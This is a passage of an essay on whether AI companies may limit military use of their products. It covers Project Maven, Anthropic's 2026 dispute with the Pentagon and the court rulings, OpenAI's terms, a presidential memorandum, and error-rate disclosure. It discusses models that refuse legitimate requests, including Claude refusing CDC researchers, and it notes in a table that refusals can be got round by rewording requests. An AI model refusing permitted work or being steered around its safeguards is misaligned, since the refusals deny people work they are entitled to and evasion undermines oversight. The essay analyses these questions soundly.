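The company that writes a drone's software can rule out a whole kind of attack with a contract clause, years before a war begins, while a technician who refuses to load a settings file might stop one batch of drones. But the company is outside the chain of command, and nobody elected it. If the argument's sixth step is right, suppliers should build what the armed forces order and leave the ethical judgement to commanders. The rival view is that the people who make a targeting system are partly responsible for that judgement.

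### How and when a company can interfere

A company usually knows nothing about a particular attack. The maker of the software in the colonel's drones would not know that her general wanted to add a town to the district, let alone that trains stop there beside a school. So a company can only limit kinds of use, and it has several ways of doing so.

| Means | When it takes effect | What the army can do about it |
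|---|---|---|
| Refusing the contract | Before the targeting cycle starts | Buy from another company |
| Terms of use | When staff choose their tools, mostly in the second and third phases | Renegotiate, or break the terms and risk a lawsuit |
| Technical restrictions, such as filters the company runs | When someone sends the model a request, in any phase up to the strike | Ask the company to lift them, or switch systems |
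| A model trained to refuse | When someone sends a request, though nobody at the company decides anything then | Reword the request, or retrain or replace the model |
| Staff protest | Between contracts, by putting pressure on managers | Wait, or find a supplier whose staff do not object |

A commander most needs advance warning of any limits on a model's use. An army that cannot buy a model knows this well in advance and can train with something else. If a model unexpectedly refuses to analyse a picture of a rocket launcher that will fire in 90 seconds, people in the targeted town may die because of a choice an engineer made for a different situation.

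### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to build software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software, which it said flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

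That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai also published AI principles that committed Google not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It is hard to say whether Maven broke that rule. The software did not fire weapons, but a tool that finds vehicles for intelligence staff also influences which ones someone later bombs.

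After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies took over, and Palantir built the version that American forces used in the Iran war. Google's employees had objected to their company's part in the business of war, and they won on that point, but the withdrawal did not make the people who appeared in the drone video any safer.

The victory was also temporary, because Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its main AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google needed nobody's permission for the change, and its staff probably had less power to resist it than in 2018. In April 2024 the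 company had fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was about terms of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024, under terms that always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal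 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objection on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the critical judgement that trained troops show every day (Amodei, 2026). His objection differs from Heyns's dignity argument because he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence. In effect, he argued that trained people in the chain of command should make the judgement, while the Pentagon defended its right to decide that for itself.

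Hegseth had ordered in January that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these two threats implied Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

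After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's most serious charge was that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", as Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, the proposal was a bad one, because it would have given an executive in San Francisco a second officer's veto without the target file, military authority or any duty to answer for the result.

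The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its terms of use. The company had no technical means of enforcing those terms, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model already in use on military systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two restrictions concerned broad areas of use. He is right that a ban on a type of use is a rule for planning and not an operational decision. But a ban that the company can lift by telephone gives it more power over operations than a ban it can never lift, because a commander who wants the ban lifted has to describe the operation and ask.

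The two exceptions did not restrict most of Claude's military uses. American forces were still using it in Maven to rank targets during the Iran war. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons applied when a weapon selects its own target, although a ranking produced days earlier can have more influence on who dies.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it publicly and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The law she applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

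The other law is broader. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Hegseth's use of it by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending any harm. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

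Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. This is a reasonable worry about a model that might refuse a request during an attack, but it is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, because the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao used nearly the same words about Claude at the appeal hearing in May.

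Neither court decided whether a company *ought* to limit how an army uses its product. Lin's ruling protects a company that publicly argues for such limits, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it expensive to insist on them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could now use the broader law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

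On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the broader law, but Lin's injunction blocks the other designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

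Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a television interview on 20 November, he complained that its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That ban is much wider than the two exceptions over which the talks collapsed.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI (2026) lists three red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called those guardrails "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone.

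The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Another clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. How strict that limit is depends on the policy behind it. The Pentagon's directive lets a commander exercise the required judgement before launch, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking OpenAI.

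The technical arrangements may restrict more than the contract's wording does. OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, with its own filters, and does not install it on drones or other equipment in the field, so a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use it. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets before launch or direct drones whose links were working. The red line covers directing drones, but the contract may not, so preventing this would depend on whether OpenAI's filters detected the request and whether OpenAI was willing to block it.

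OpenAI kept more technical control over its product than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see the risk scores that its classified model assigned to prompts. OpenAI also says it does not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training, so the D.C. Circuit's concern about training could apply to its models too. The Pentagon was willing to accept these terms, which suggests that it objected more to Anthropic's explicit ban than to the risk of a supplier interfering.

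In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The announcement does not describe the terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all eight companies agreed to "any lawful use" of their systems.

### The presidential memorandum

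The directive in that title is NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 that also ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. It requires military AI to respect the chain of command. A supplier is outside that chain, so neither the company nor its model may countermand a lawful order.

Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

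A company can decline to bid for the work without breaking any of these rules, but building in a remote off switch would plainly break them. Terms of use are harder to classify because they do not physically stop an officer from doing anything, yet an agency could easily treat them as a way of preventing use. A model trained to refuse might fail a separate requirement that people be able to steer a system towards their objectives. The White House's summary describes the rule as a ban on interference "without prior approval", so OpenAI's filters may be acceptable because the Pentagon agreed to them.

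The rule against remote interference is sensible in itself, because commanders cannot plan around a weapon that an outsider may switch off. The memorandum's rules on accountability are narrower than its praise of the chain of command suggests. Commanders and agency heads must answer for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also adds no rule on who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, so that question is left to existing military and criminal law. It orders training on what AI can do, where it fails and what its use implies, but does not mention ethics. The White House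 has therefore reserved ethical judgements about targeting for the chain of command without requiring anyone in it to get better at making them.

### A maker who knows the model misidentifies people

A company has the best claim to set limits when it knows something about its product that the military does not. Suppose a company's tests show that at dusk its software recognises 95 per cent of fighters but also labels 8 per cent of civilians as fighters. An air force wants to use it in two places, each with 1,000 people in view.

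| | Fighters correctly labelled | Civilians labelled as fighters | Share of labelled people who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trench line with 900 fighters and 100 civilians | 855 | 8 | About 1% |
| A town with 50 fighters and 950 civilians | About 48 | 76 | About 61% |

The company knows the 8 per cent figure and the commander knows roughly how many civilians live in each place, but each needs both facts to see that the same software is fairly dependable over the trenches and terrible over the town. The company must therefore at least disclose its results. American law already gives it a reason to do so. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor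 knew about.

The air force may have a good reason to use the software over the town despite the warning. Its analysts might check every label against other intelligence and catch nine in ten mistakes, leaving about eight civilians wrongly labelled instead of 76. The company probably knows less about those checks than about its own software, so a flat ban on using it over towns could be too crude. But if the air force has no such checks, the company would be supplying the software knowing that most of the people it picks out will be civilians. Sparrow would say that the air force takes on responsibility by ignoring the warning. The company would still share responsibility, because it could have refused to supply the software.

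Under the most defensible limit, a company would state the conditions in which it has tested its product, forbid use outside them, and lift the ban when new tests justify it. Anthropic's reliability argument fits this pattern fairly well. Amodei says that the company offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept. But Anthropic did not say what error rate would be low enough, so nobody outside the company can tell when its reason for the ban no longer applies.

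Choosing that figure is partly an ethical judgement, but the company would be deciding only what it is willing to sell, not whom to attack. The army could buy a different product, or test this one and challenge the result. The court's account of the facts suggests that the Pentagon can do such testing, since it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

### A maker who objects to a lawful war

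Suppose the software works very well, the legislature has authorised the war and the strikes are lawful, but the company's directors think the war is wrong. Their knowledge of the product does not help them judge whether the war is just, and they are no better informed about that than other citizens.

The directors of AI companies can still refuse to take part in targeting. Citizens can decline to join a volunteer army without claiming to be wiser than the government, and someone who writes targeting software contributes far more to the killing than an ordinary taxpayer. This is a good argument for turning down a contract or letting one expire, as Google did, but it does not give the directors a right to stop others from fighting.

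Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that operations depend on. Something like this happened in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with sea drones that needed Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Elon Musk said he refused to switch the service on there because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He may have sincerely feared escalation, but Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, its target was military, and he answered to neither the Ukrainian nor the American government for the decision.

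The objection that companies lack a democratic mandate is strong against what Musk did but weak against Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon signed, offered to help move the work to another provider, and said it would keep supplying its models in the meantime. Hegseth himself said there were many other vendors. While that is true, a company's refusal leaves elected leaders free to buy what they want elsewhere. The objection would be much stronger if only one company could supply the technology, or if every capable company insisted on the same limit. A legislature would then have good reason to decide the question itself.

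The opposite worry is that companies set limits out of self-interest. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the government's measures took effect, which makes it less likely that its refusal was only marketing. But a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, and the refusal did no lasting visible damage to the company, which investors valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. Its motives matter less than whether others can check its reasons. Independent testing can expose a false claim about error rates, but it can't show whether a war is unjust.

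The sixth step is too strong if it means that suppliers may leave every ethical judgement to the customer. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, who had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz knowing that the SS used it to murder people. They commanded nobody and had only filled orders. A software company that knows its customer is using its product to massacre civilians has to stop supplying it, even in the middle of an operation and even if the customer is its own government. In a lawful war that its directors merely oppose, the company may refuse new work, but it should give notice and finish the work that troops already depend on.

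### Who does the reasoning inside a company

Amodei, who trained as a physicist, argued Anthropic's case himself in emails to Michael and took the company's head of policy to the meeting with Hegseth. At Google the first objections came from engineers, and probably few of them had planned an air strike or studied the ethics of war. Some companies employ people who have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher with a doctorate, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character and values. Her training, like that of the ethicist in the operations room, does not prove that her judgments are better than an officer's.

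Much of the reasoning probably happens lower down in the company. When engineers train a model to refuse, someone writes the example requests and someone else marks which answers are acceptable. The people who set a filter's threshold decide how many legitimate requests it may block to catch a dangerous one. These ethical choices may affect what happens in battle, and the people who make them may never learn how.

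Ethics boards have a poor record of binding the companies that set them up. Google appointed an outside council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. In 2022 the board that advised Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway, as a defence against school shootings. Nine of the twelve members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project, but a board cannot use mass resignation repeatedly.

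The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities, from retired senior officers, and from Catholic theologians and ethicists. Support from both retired officers and competitors' employees is striking, but people who file briefs have chosen to speak up, so the briefs do not show what most officers or engineers think.

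A commander who makes a reckless decision can lose her post or face a court martial, and her orders come ultimately from an elected president. A chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, who may reward a decision that gets people killed or punish one that saves lives. Nobody in either hierarchy answers to the civilians where the drones operate. A company could partly make up for this lack of accountability by naming the person who sets its limits, giving its test results to the military lawyers who review the weapon, and recording every military request its model or filters refuse. Investigators could then ask that person to explain a refusal that led to deaths, as they can already ask an officer to explain an attack.
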